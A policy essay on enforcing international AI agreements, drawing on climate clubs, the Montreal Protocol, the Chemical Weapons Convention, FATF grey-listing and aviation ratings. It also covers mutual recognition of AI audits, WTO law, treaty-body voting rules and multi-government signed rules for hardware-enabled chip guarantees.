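A state that stays out of an AI agreement could enjoy most of the added safety without taking on any of its obligations. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that no higher authority can force a state to join a treaty, so the members have to make joining worthwhile. A trade penalty can do this once enough countries have joined, because each remaining country then prefers joining to losing much of the world market.

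*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies this idea to climate change in a numerical model that divides the world into 15 regions. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region joins only if joining raises its national income. In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that has a carbon price of $25 a ton and already includes the other rich countries.

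| Tariff on outsiders | US income effect if it joins | US income effect if it stays out | Yearly gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 per cent | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out, because it benefits from other countries' cuts while making few of its own. The tariff makes joining worth $52.3 billion a year more to the United States, relative to staying out. Of this, $15.6 billion is damage it avoids, and $36.7 billion is what it gains by taxing imports from countries that have not joined.

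In Nordhaus's full results, no region joins without a tariff. At carbon prices up to $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent brings every region in. At $50, it takes a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve over nine-tenths of the possible gains, and at $100 some regions stay out even with a 10 per cent tariff. The tariff fails at high carbon prices because the obligations become so expensive. The $100 price would cut emissions by 72 per cent, eight times as much as the $12.50 price. If costs rise with the square of the cut, as Nordhaus assumes in his basic equations, the larger cut costs 64 times as much, while the same tariff hurts an outsider no more than before.

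An AI agreement would probably follow the same pattern. A modest penalty might persuade a country to register its chips, but would hardly persuade it to give up a frontier industry. The effect would also vary between countries. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the versions of the climate club that have a tariff, and India in 53 per cent, mainly because regions differ in how much they trade and how much carbon their industries emit.

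Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, that members do not pay one another to join, and that countries have changed trade law to allow the tariffs. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, since China has already used its control of rare-earth minerals in trade disputes. A study summarised by the research library Altiorem allowed for retaliation and found that sanctions can stabilise large coalitions but may destabilise small ones. Cirone and Urpelainen (2013) argue in *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* that sanctions also make it cheaper for a country to act alone, so the others may expect it to act anyway and see less need for an agreement.

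A club can also require less of some countries. In Iverson (2024), *Tiered Climate Clubs*, the United States and the European Union form a first tier, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, this arrangement produces four and a half times as much abatement as no coordination. An AI agreement could similarly set partners' duties as a share of those the United States and China accepted. Those two countries would then have to limit themselves before they could ask much of others.

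Members must also be willing to carry out the penalty. Nordhaus's small tariffs meet this condition because they benefit the countries that impose them. A ban on selling chips does not, since every refused sale costs Nvidia or ASML money. But Barrett gives another reason a trade ban can be credible. If members of the ozone treaty had kept trading with outsiders, production could have moved outside the treaty and undone the members' efforts. A government that strictly limited its own AI developers would have the same reason to keep chips away from places where developers could escape the limits, whereas for a government without such limits, the main effect of a ban would be lost sales.

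### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as CFCs. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* sets out the protocol's trade rules. Parties had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties. The restrictions extend to chemicals added later, because a country that does not accept an addition counts as a non-party for that chemical.

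Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-party can be exempted from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies and it has submitted data to prove this. An AI agreement could include a similar clause for Taiwan, which might follow the rules but be unable to sign. The clause would need careful wording, because the Montreal Protocol's exemption applies to a "State" and Taiwan's statehood is disputed.

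Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers of ozone-depleting substances, and every state had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that no state has withdrawn.

It is hard to say how much of this success the trade bans explain. Brack reports that even the negotiators later disagreed about how much the bans were meant to attract members. Countries may also have joined because chemical companies were developing profitable substitutes and rich members paid developing countries' compliance costs. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how far one government's decision to join the protocol sped up or delayed others. But governments may follow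 one another for reasons other than trade, and Beron and colleagues (2003) dispute that the trade rules made joining more attractive. The threat of trade restrictions did seem to work on Russia, which was already a member. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this was enough.

*Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) examines 647 environmental agreements. In a draft of the article, each additional type of provision that restricts trade is associated with about 15 per cent more countries joining later. Provisions that encourage trade show no such association. This is only a correlation, and part of it may reflect the size of the founding members' economies. Controlling for the founders' combined GDP reduces the estimate for an index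 of trade restrictions by more than a third and leaves it only weakly significant. Outsiders may care less about the number of restrictions than about the size of the market they could lose.

The same article describes a case similar to the problem of compute havens. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners pressed the governments of those countries to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fishing rules and became members. Similarly, a data-centre company that had moved abroad to avoid inspections might ask its new host country to accept them if its customers were no longer allowed to buy from it.

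Trade can also work as a reward. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that regional trade agreements are associated with faster ratification of amendments to the Montreal Protocol, and that ratification was faster still when the trade agreement required participation in the protocol. A country could therefore offer partners a wider trade deal on condition that they join an AI agreement, which would put more at stake than trade in AI products alone.

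### Chemical weapons and the fear of lost exports

The Montreal Protocol relies on members' own reports, so its success is weak evidence on whether trade conditions make states admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test because its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention groups chemicals into three schedules. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, with non-parties. Since April 2000, three years after the convention took effect, the same ban has covered Schedule 2 chemicals, some of which have commercial uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, and members can still export them to a non-party if its government certifies how the buyer will use them.

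The trade rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention gave American companies a reason to want inspections. In early 1997, before the US Senate had approved the convention, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost the industry about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it on 24 April, five days before it took effect. The industry's support made it harder to argue that inspections would ruin American companies. But senators also had other reasons to vote for a ban on chemical weapons, and the industry knew what to expect from the inspections because it had helped design them.

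The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions also put pressure on the United States because of their timing. Other countries were about to bring the treaty into force without it, so the restrictions would have hurt American exporters. In 2001 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not go ahead with an inspection protocol without the United States, so American drug companies never faced a similar loss. A trade penalty in an AI agreement would put little pressure on the United States unless other large markets were prepared to start first.

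By 2025, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but some governments did not respond to its trade rules. Egypt and North Korea had not signed, and Israel had signed but not ratified. Syria was under the ban on Schedule 2 trade for thirteen years before it joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening military strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

### Money-laundering lists and the banks that enforce them

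The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. It writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries visit each country and judge its laws and how well they work. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" while the country carries out an agreed plan to fix them. The FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and calls on other countries to take measures against them.

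Banks do much of the enforcement. Morse (2022) explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that banks use the FATF's lists to judge risk, and may ask customers from a listed country for more documents, delay their payments or close their accounts. This gives local banks and businesses a reason to press their own government for better laws. Using statistical analysis, Morse finds that listing made countries more likely to outlaw terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards.

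In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Listed countries may already be in political or economic trouble, which would also drive investors away. The researchers used machine learning to choose what to adjust for, but no such method can fully remove this problem. The estimate also measures only the fall in inflows, and a government still has to decide whether reform is worth the effort.

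The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey-listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022. The country responded by increasing its investigations and fines, and it left the list in February 2024. A government whose economy depends on foreign investors and banks has a strong reason to cooperate with assessors, even without a threat of formal sanctions.

### Aviation ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The FAA checks whether an authority supervises its airlines according to the UN civil aviation agency's standards. If the authority fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. US airlines also have to stop putting their own flight numbers on those airlines' flights.

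The FAA downgraded India's rating in January 2014, after finding weaknesses in its regulator the previous September. India's cabinet approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors days before the announcement, and the country regained the top rating in April 2015. Mexico took more than two years to regain it, from May 2021 to September 2023. Bangladesh, whose national airline had already stopped flying to New York, kept the lower rating for more than a decade.

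The timing in India suggests that the threat of a downgrade worked, but a few cases cannot show how many inspectors governments would have hired anyway. The cases do suggest that a narrow penalty can still matter. The FAA stopped Indian airlines from growing in a market they wanted, but it left their existing routes open and did not restrict India's other exports. The Indian government also knew what it had to do to remove the restriction.

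### Compliance on paper and harm to poor countries

A government under pressure may pass a law and do little to apply it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still had serious trouble making them work. International investigators also found Syria's air force responsible for chemical weapons attacks in 2017, after the country had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

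The results of one undercover study are more encouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world to ask about setting up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens, which had long been under pressure, asked for proof of identity more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries. The pressure seems to have changed how people in the havens did business, though the powerful countries that promoted the rules escaped much of it.

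AI assessors could run a similar test by hiding a dangerous ability in a model, giving the model to a country's AI institute, and seeing whether its examiners find the ability. Reviewing the country's laws would not reveal whether an institute with impressive legal powers had almost no staff. Assessors would need to test the American and British institutes in the same way, or partners could fairly complain of a double standard.

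The other main objection is that penalties hurt poor countries most. A bank may decide that a small country's business is not worth the extra checks and leave, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. Nordhaus would exempt countries until they reached middle income. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against real free-riders, and that helping countries pay for compliance helps make sanctions fair. An AI agreement could exempt countries with few chips, because penalising them would do a lot of harm and add little to safety. A country's exemption would have to end if a foreign company built a large data centre there.

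### Giving partners' companies a right to sell

The European Union already ties market entry to rules on AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI there, wherever it is based. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Scholefield and colleagues compare the act with the 2023 certification proposal because both use market access to enforce standards.

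The EU AI Act puts its conditions on companies, so a government gains nothing from it by admitting inspectors. If South Korea opened all its data centres, Korean companies would face the same checks in Europe as companies from a country that had refused. The act also exempts military AI and most research on models that are not yet on the market. A developer could avoid much of it by keeping its most dangerous model for its own use.

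Mutual recognition of audits would give governments a reason to join an inspection regime. Members would agree on what an audit must cover and accept audits by one another's approved examiners. If a Japanese developer passed in Japan, it could sell in Europe, Canada and South Korea without further tests. Suppose ten countries each require an audit and twenty companies want to sell in all of them. Mutual recognition would cut the number of audits for each round of models from 200 to twenty, which matters when few people know how to test frontier models.

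Governments can recognize each other's product checks in two ways. In the simpler one, each market keeps its own rules and lets foreign examiners check that products meet them. The European Union has such agreements with several countries, including the United States and Japan, for some products. The EU's AI Act lets examiners from a country with such an agreement assess the high-risk AI systems that need an outside check, such as some that identify people by their faces. Governments can also accept each other's rules as equivalent, which saves companies more work but requires governments to give up more control.

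The right to sell would count as a benefit only if it were clear. An agreement could give members 30 days to object to an audit and list the permitted grounds for objecting. If a member blocked a Korean product without giving one of those grounds, South Korea could immediately show that the member had broken the agreement. In the joining condition, such a right would raise *q*, because a government could see every month whether other members were keeping their word and could withdraw its own recognition if they were not.

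In return, partners would have to let outsiders check their examiners, because no country would accept audits from an institute it knew nothing about. Members could also limit recognition to countries that had registered their chips and admitted inspectors. Companies that wanted to export AI products would then have a reason to support inspections at home, as American chemical companies did in 1997.

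Scholefield and colleagues note that audits of security and management in other high-risk industries are better established and more standardised than audits of AI models. They also probably expose less sensitive information, so members could recognise them first. Recognising model tests would take longer, though the British and American institutes have already worked together on tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

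European and American aviation regulators normally rely heavily on each other's approval of new aircraft. That trust failed after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. European regulators grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, and later carried out their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement would need a similar emergency right to suspend recognition, with a deadline for explaining the decision so that governments could not easily use this right to protect their own companies.

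A right to sell AI would be more valuable to some partners than to others. It would help Japan, South Korea, Canada and France, which have companies that build AI products. It would do little for the Netherlands, whose chip-equipment maker ASML does not need an AI audit to sell its machines, or for Norway, which mainly hosts computers owned by others.

### What trade law permits

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to treat one another's goods and services equally. A ban on trade with countries that refuse AI inspections would break that promise unless an exception applied. Barrett thought in 1999 that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans plainly discriminated between countries, but no government had complained about them. An AI agreement could not count on the same tolerance, since China brought a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022.

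The WTO's general exceptions allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, as long as a country does not apply them arbitrarily. The same condition applies to the exception for conserving natural resources, which was tested in a dispute over shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective to its own, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy in 2001. An AI agreement would therefore be easier to defend if it let non-parties trade once they had shown that they followed the same rules, as the Montreal Protocol does.

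WTO rules also make an exception for essential security interests, which covers trade that supplies armed forces and measures taken during war or another emergency in international relations. Governments could reasonably argue that it lets them withhold advanced chips from a hostile state. They would find it harder to justify a tariff on cars from a friendly country that had refused inspectors. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

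Mutual recognition has a firmer legal basis. WTO rules on services allow members to recognise each other's standards and certificates, provided they give other countries a fair chance to negotiate entry or show that their own standards are good enough. A recognition agreement open only to American allies could break this rule, but one open to any country that passed the same assessment probably would not.

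Governments could also change the trade rules. Nordhaus wanted amendments to trade law that would allow climate tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, but he warned against using the approach for every worthy cause. A waiver would be quicker than an amendment. In 2003 the WTO granted one for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds from financing rebel armies, so that countries in the scheme could refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. A waiver for AI would need support from at least three-quarters of WTO members, and in practice probably from both the United States and China.

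These rules may restrain governments less than they appear to. The WTO has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. It would still risk retaliation, which could do more damage than losing the case.

### Whether AI can be stopped at a border

Trade restrictions are hard to enforce even on chemicals. Smugglers brought large amounts of banned CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, although customs officers could open a container and test what was inside. They cannot inspect an AI service this way, because it arrives as encrypted data and the computer that produced it may be on another continent.

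| What crosses the border | How members could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Export licences and customs checks | Smuggling, and renting chips in another country |
| AI services sold online | Orders to developers, payment companies and app stores | Users can hide their location |
| Open models | Limits on companies that host or use them | Anyone can keep and share a copy |
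| Goods and software made with AI | Supplier declarations and audits | The product may contain no trace of the AI |

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted to stop ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

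Determined individuals could keep using a forbidden service, but a bank or hospital would find it much harder because it needs contracts, invoices and technical support, and its auditors would notice payments to a banned supplier. A developer that could not sell to large European companies would lose a lot of revenue even if many Europeans still used its chatbot in secret. A ban could therefore work reasonably well as a penalty on a company that wanted to make money abroad. It would do much less to protect people from a dangerous model, since an attacker would ignore it.

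Goods made with AI would be the hardest to control. The Montreal Protocol required its members to study a ban on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided a ban was not feasible. A car designed with help from an uncertified model would pose the same problem. The 2023 proposal to ban such goods would probably have to be limited to a few products whose makers already keep detailed records, such as medicines and aircraft.

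A public list like the FATF's may work better where customs officers cannot see the product. An agreed body could name countries that refused inspectors or failed to supervise their developers. Cloud companies, insurers and large customers would then judge how much extra risk AI from those countries carried, and could ask for more evidence or buy elsewhere. The body would not need to inspect every transaction, but companies would have to trust its assessments more than the sales claims of a cheaper supplier.

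## Whether votes and seats make states more willing to be inspected

A body that publishes a list of countries with weak AI oversight could badly damage those countries, so partners will want to know who runs it. Giving partners votes could make an agreement more attractive to them. They could block rules that would expose their secrets, which lowers *C*, the cost of the obligations, and stop the leading states from changing the terms later, which raises *q*, the chance that the promise is kept. But every other member would have a vote too, and some might use it to protect a state that cheats.

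Vetoes make it much harder to punish violations. Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty members must decide whether to punish a clear violation, and each has a 5 per cent chance of objecting for reasons of its own. The decision passes only 36 per cent of the time if any member can block it, but more than 99 per cent of the time if it needs two-thirds of the votes. The second figure is too high for real governments, because allies tend to object together.

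### How three treaty bodies divide power

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors judges whether states are complying with their safeguards agreements and can report those that aren't to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member state in any region that has none among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two years, mostly by regional quota. Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, so even the United States has no veto.

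*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) uses the agency's archives to show that members have quarrelled over these seats for seventy years. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a major supplier of uranium, wanted guaranteed representation for the producers "without whom there would be no Agency". It got a share in two rotating seats, but an amendment abolished them in 1973. The Netherlands could make the same argument today because of ASML, but a seat based on one scarce product might not last.

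Regions with many members but little nuclear technology did worse at getting seats on the Board. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats, mainly to help Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some governors called "second-class membership". Pakistan calculated in 1977 that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for a seat.

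An amendment adopted in 1999 would enlarge the Board to 43, but it has not taken effect. Mayhew reports that 68 members had accepted it by 2025, when 120 acceptances were needed. Eight members accepted it between 2017 and 2025, but the target rises by more than one a year as new countries join the agency, so the gap is growing. The amendment also requires a list that places every member in a region, and Arab states have resisted including Israel in their region. Partners in an AI agreement should therefore agree on how to allocate seats, and how to revise the allocation, before they sign. That will be hard, since an IAEA working group tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single measure was adequate. Ranking countries by AI strength would be harder still, because the order could change within a year or two.

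Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to which every state party belongs. Its 41-member Executive Council supervises the technical staff, including the inspectors. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Five regional groups choose 40 of the members, and Asia and Latin America take turns filling the last seat. As a rule, 16 seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions: five in the Western group, four in Asia, three each in Africa and Latin America, and one in Eastern Europe. Because this rule compares countries only within their own region, an AI council built the same way could give the United Arab Emirates a seat for its data centres, however they compared with American ones.

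The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Its Executive Committee has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group.

If all seven donors and three recipients voted to send outside auditors into recipients' factories, they would have ten of the fourteen votes, more than two-thirds, but the proposal would fail because only three of the seven recipients had agreed. A proposal for larger grants would also fail if all seven recipients but only three donors voted for it. Four members of either group can block a decision, but no single country can.

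| | IAEA Board | Chemical weapons Executive Council | Multilateral Fund committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 | 41 | 14 |
| Basis for seats | 13 by nuclear technology, 22 by election | Region, with 16 for large chemical industries | 7 donors, 7 recipients |
| Votes needed if all members vote | 18 | 28 | 10, including 4 from each group |
| Fewest votes that can block | 18 | 14 | 4 from one group |

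An AI agreement could use the fund's rule to decide what members receive. States that supply chips and models would hold half the seats, and states that admit inspectors in return would hold the other half. The United States could not decide by itself to reduce the supply of chips, although it could ignore a decision it disliked.

### Whether a voice brought states in

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and found that their governing bodies try to balance national capability against geographic representation. They expect AI institutions to face the same choice. Their case studies describe how governments shared power, but do not test whether sharing it persuaded any state to join.

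The nuclear record offers little evidence that votes and seats make states more willing to be inspected. West Germany and Italy gained designated seats when the IAEA Board grew in 1973, and they ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. But both governments had been waiting for Euratom to conclude its inspection agreement, which it did in April 1973. Japan had held a designated seat since 1957 but did not ratify until 1976. India had held one for just as long and never joined the treaty. Kazakhstan accepted inspections without any prospect of a seat. Only members of a regional group can be elected to the Board, and Kazakhstan complained in 2021 that it had spent 30 years trying to join one.

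The IAEA Board of Governors may not be a fair test of whether seats make states more willing to be inspected, because the IAEA awarded designated seats for advancement in nuclear technology and did not require their holders to accept full inspections. India could keep its seat whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement could reserve seats for states that had already opened their data centres to inspectors.

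Governments at least thought the seats mattered. At a conference in 1968, soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, non-nuclear states asked for a more representative IAEA Board. Two years later, the Soviet Union warned that upsetting the Board's political balance might discourage countries from joining the treaty. It had its own reason to say so, because it opposed a plan to give Western Europe more seats. The plan passed by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions.

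The ozone talks are more encouraging. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people and a growing demand for refrigerators, stayed out of the original protocol. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for substitutes. Several donors wanted any fund to be run by the World Bank, where votes depend largely on financial shares. Developing countries wanted a body that answered to all the treaty's members. They compromised in London in June 1990. The World Bank and UN agencies would carry out projects, and a committee with equal seats for developed and developing countries would control the money. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

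This sequence shows that developing countries cared enough about control to bargain for it. But control may not have been why China and India joined, because they were offered money at the same time. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if both countries joined. Trade restrictions on non-parties were also getting tighter. Neither country had to accept foreign inspections in return for a vote.

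Comparing many treaties does not easily show whether votes make states more willing to be inspected, because governments choose voting rules with particular members in mind. Votes will look less effective than they are if negotiators offer the most votes to the most reluctant states, and more effective than they are if states that already trust one another share power freely. *Balancing Design Objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the voting rules of more than 200 international organisations, but mainly to explain why founders chose them. Compliance is no easier to interpret. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) found that much of the apparent effect of one IMF commitment came from differences between the countries that accepted it and those that did not.

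A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. For *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had students play a game in which each could gain by not cooperating. The students voted on whether to penalise this, and a computer then randomly either followed the vote or imposed its own choice. The penalty produced more cooperation when the students had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among students who had voted the same way. Having a say can therefore change behaviour in itself. It is much less certain that it would influence a defence ministry with secrets to protect. The United States, for example, rejected the biological weapons protocol after helping to negotiate it for years.

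### What voting has done to enforcement

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, but the IAEA Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Much of the delay came from Britain, France and Germany, which were trying to negotiate a settlement first. The Board adopted the finding by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela cast the only vote against, and could have blocked the finding alone if the Board had required unanimity. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to three.

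Russia was able to block investigators from assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria at the Security Council, where it has a veto, but not at the OPCW, where it has none. In November 2017 it used its veto to end the mandate of the international team that identified the attackers. The following June, OPCW members voted to give their own inspectorate the power to assign blame. When Russia and China tried to reopen the decision, members rejected the attempt by 82 votes to 30, according to AP. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights.

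Russia lost its own seat on the Executive Council for the first time in 2023, while Ukraine won one. FDD (2024), an American think tank that favours more pressure on Moscow, attributes this to Western unity and to rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction. It also complains that members had still imposed no consequences on Russia for using chemical weapons, which suggests that a powerful member is easier to outvote than to bring into compliance. The disputes have also made other cooperation harder. SIPRI reports that members could not agree in 2023 on how a review of the convention should describe Syria's violations.

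The designers of the Chemical Weapons Convention took most care to stop politics from delaying inspections. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Council then has 12 hours to stop it, which requires the votes of three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 members would have to object. Masahiko Asada, a legal scholar, concludes that a request would lead to an inspection almost automatically.

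Unlike the chemical weapons rule, Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement requires its Council's unanimous approval for an inspection, so a partner would have little hope of seeing inside an American or Chinese data centre. The chemical weapons rule is better for a state that has more to fear from other countries' data centres than from inspections of its own.

A strong right to demand inspections is of limited use if states are afraid to use it. Robert Mathews, an Australian who helped to draft the Chemical Weapons Convention, recalls that some people expected three or four challenge inspections a year. Members had still not requested one when they reviewed the convention in 2023. They have preferred to ask one another for clarification. Requesting an inspection implies an accusation, which is a serious diplomatic step, and the accused state can respond with an accusation of its own. An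 AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by choosing some sites at random, so that a visit implied no suspicion.

The inspection itself would also need different rules for AI. Asada explains that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive and can then keep them waiting for up to 108 hours. It can also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which are what AI inspectors would come to examine. Traces of chemical weapons are hard to clean up in five days, but an operator could delete a training log in seconds. Even a right to immediate inspection would be of little use unless tamper-resistant devices were already keeping the records.

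### Rules that several governments must sign

Governments might also build votes into the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips that share a sealed case with a second processor, which controls what the chip may do. The processor would obey a new rule only if enough governments had signed it cryptographically. A cryptographic signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Aarne and Petrie call the governments that sign "approvers", and their simplest version would work as follows:

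1. The factory stores every approver's public key in the processor.
2. The approvers negotiate a rule, for example that chips must refuse training runs above a certain size unless the model has passed safety tests. Each approver signs it with its private key.
3. The chip's owner installs the rule. The processor checks the signatures and rejects the rule if one is missing.
4. The rule expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months. A chip without a valid rule stops working, so owners cannot avoid new rules by ignoring them.
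5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new rule, a majority of them can extend the old one.

The approvers would mostly be large states, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key and act as a single approver. If Norway, Chile and forty others held such a key, the United States and China could not exempt their own new chips from a limit, or set a stricter limit for other countries' chips, without the group's approval. The members would not have to trust either government to respect the vote. In the joining condition, this would raise *q* for promises about what chips may do, but the key would not let members force the United States to deliver more chips. The group would also need its own voting rule, and a country that often lost those votes would gain little.

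Governments could require a set number of votes instead of unanimity. If a rule needed seven of ten votes, any state or group with four could block it. Large states would probably demand enough votes to block rules, because the others could otherwise pass one that slowed down a chip or model used mainly in one country.

A separate arrangement could protect partners from having their chips turned off. Suppose each chip needs a regularly renewed licence, and a signature from any one of five governments is enough to renew it. A hospital in Oslo would lose its computers only if all five refused to sign. This would remove much of the danger of one government controlling a kill-switch, but it would also make it hard to shut down a real violator that one of the five supported.

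Aarne and Petrie identify blocked updates as one of the main weaknesses. If every approver must sign, the rules can be no stricter than the least worried government will accept, and negotiations may be too slow to keep up with the technology. An approver could also refuse to sign until it got what it wanted, while the date on which everyone's chips would lock came closer. Letting a majority extend the old rule reduces this danger, but with only three approvers, two can still threaten the third.

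If one signature were enough to extend a rule, a government could agree to a strict new rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Chips can report which rule they are running, but the government might claim that the chips running the old one had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that will not sign two conflicting rules, but leave the details to further research. They also propose a basic set of permissions that would let small or previously approved computations continue if all else failed, though they expect this to be very difficult to build at first.

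Undetected circumvention would be more dangerous. If a state found a flaw that freed its own chips, it could train whatever it liked while everyone else's chips still obeyed the rules, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. A simple model in the same report shows why this matters. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and losing an AI race a value of 0. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe for everyone. A state that cheats first and has a probability *p* of winning can then expect

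1.5 × 0.9 × *p*.

Cheating is worthwhile if its value is more than 1, which happens when *p* is above about 0.74. If the other side can respond at once, *p* might be 0.6, making cheating worth only 0.81. If the other side's chips stay locked for months, *p* might be 0.8, making cheating worth 1.08. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how a device meant to enforce an agreement could tempt a state to break it.

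For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. A partner in a verification-only agreement would give up its machine-enforced vote, but it could respond as soon as it learned that another state was cheating. The partner might reasonably ask for verification first, and for signed rules only after independent experts had spent years trying to break the chips. Even then, the rules would not bind older chips without the second processor.

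### What a partner could ask for short of a veto

South Korea could ask for some inspectors to be Korean, which would be a modest request with good precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only citizens of member states can serve as inspectors, so a country must join to supply any. Inspectors may not take instructions from their governments, and a Korean inspector in California could not report privately to Seoul. South Korea would still gain people who knew how inspections worked and could help it prepare for its own. If it wanted its own representative present, it could ask to send an observer. The convention lets a state that requests a challenge inspection send one if the inspected state agrees, and a refusal goes into the final report. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent overseers from each major bloc at the factories that make guarantee processors.

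Partners would also have reason to protect the inspectorate from the agreement's strongest members. In late 2001 the United States accused the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, of poor management, and in April 2002 members voted at a special session to dismiss him, as Mathews recounts. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. An AI agreement could give its chief inspector a single fixed term and allow dismissal only for listed reasons and by a two-thirds vote.

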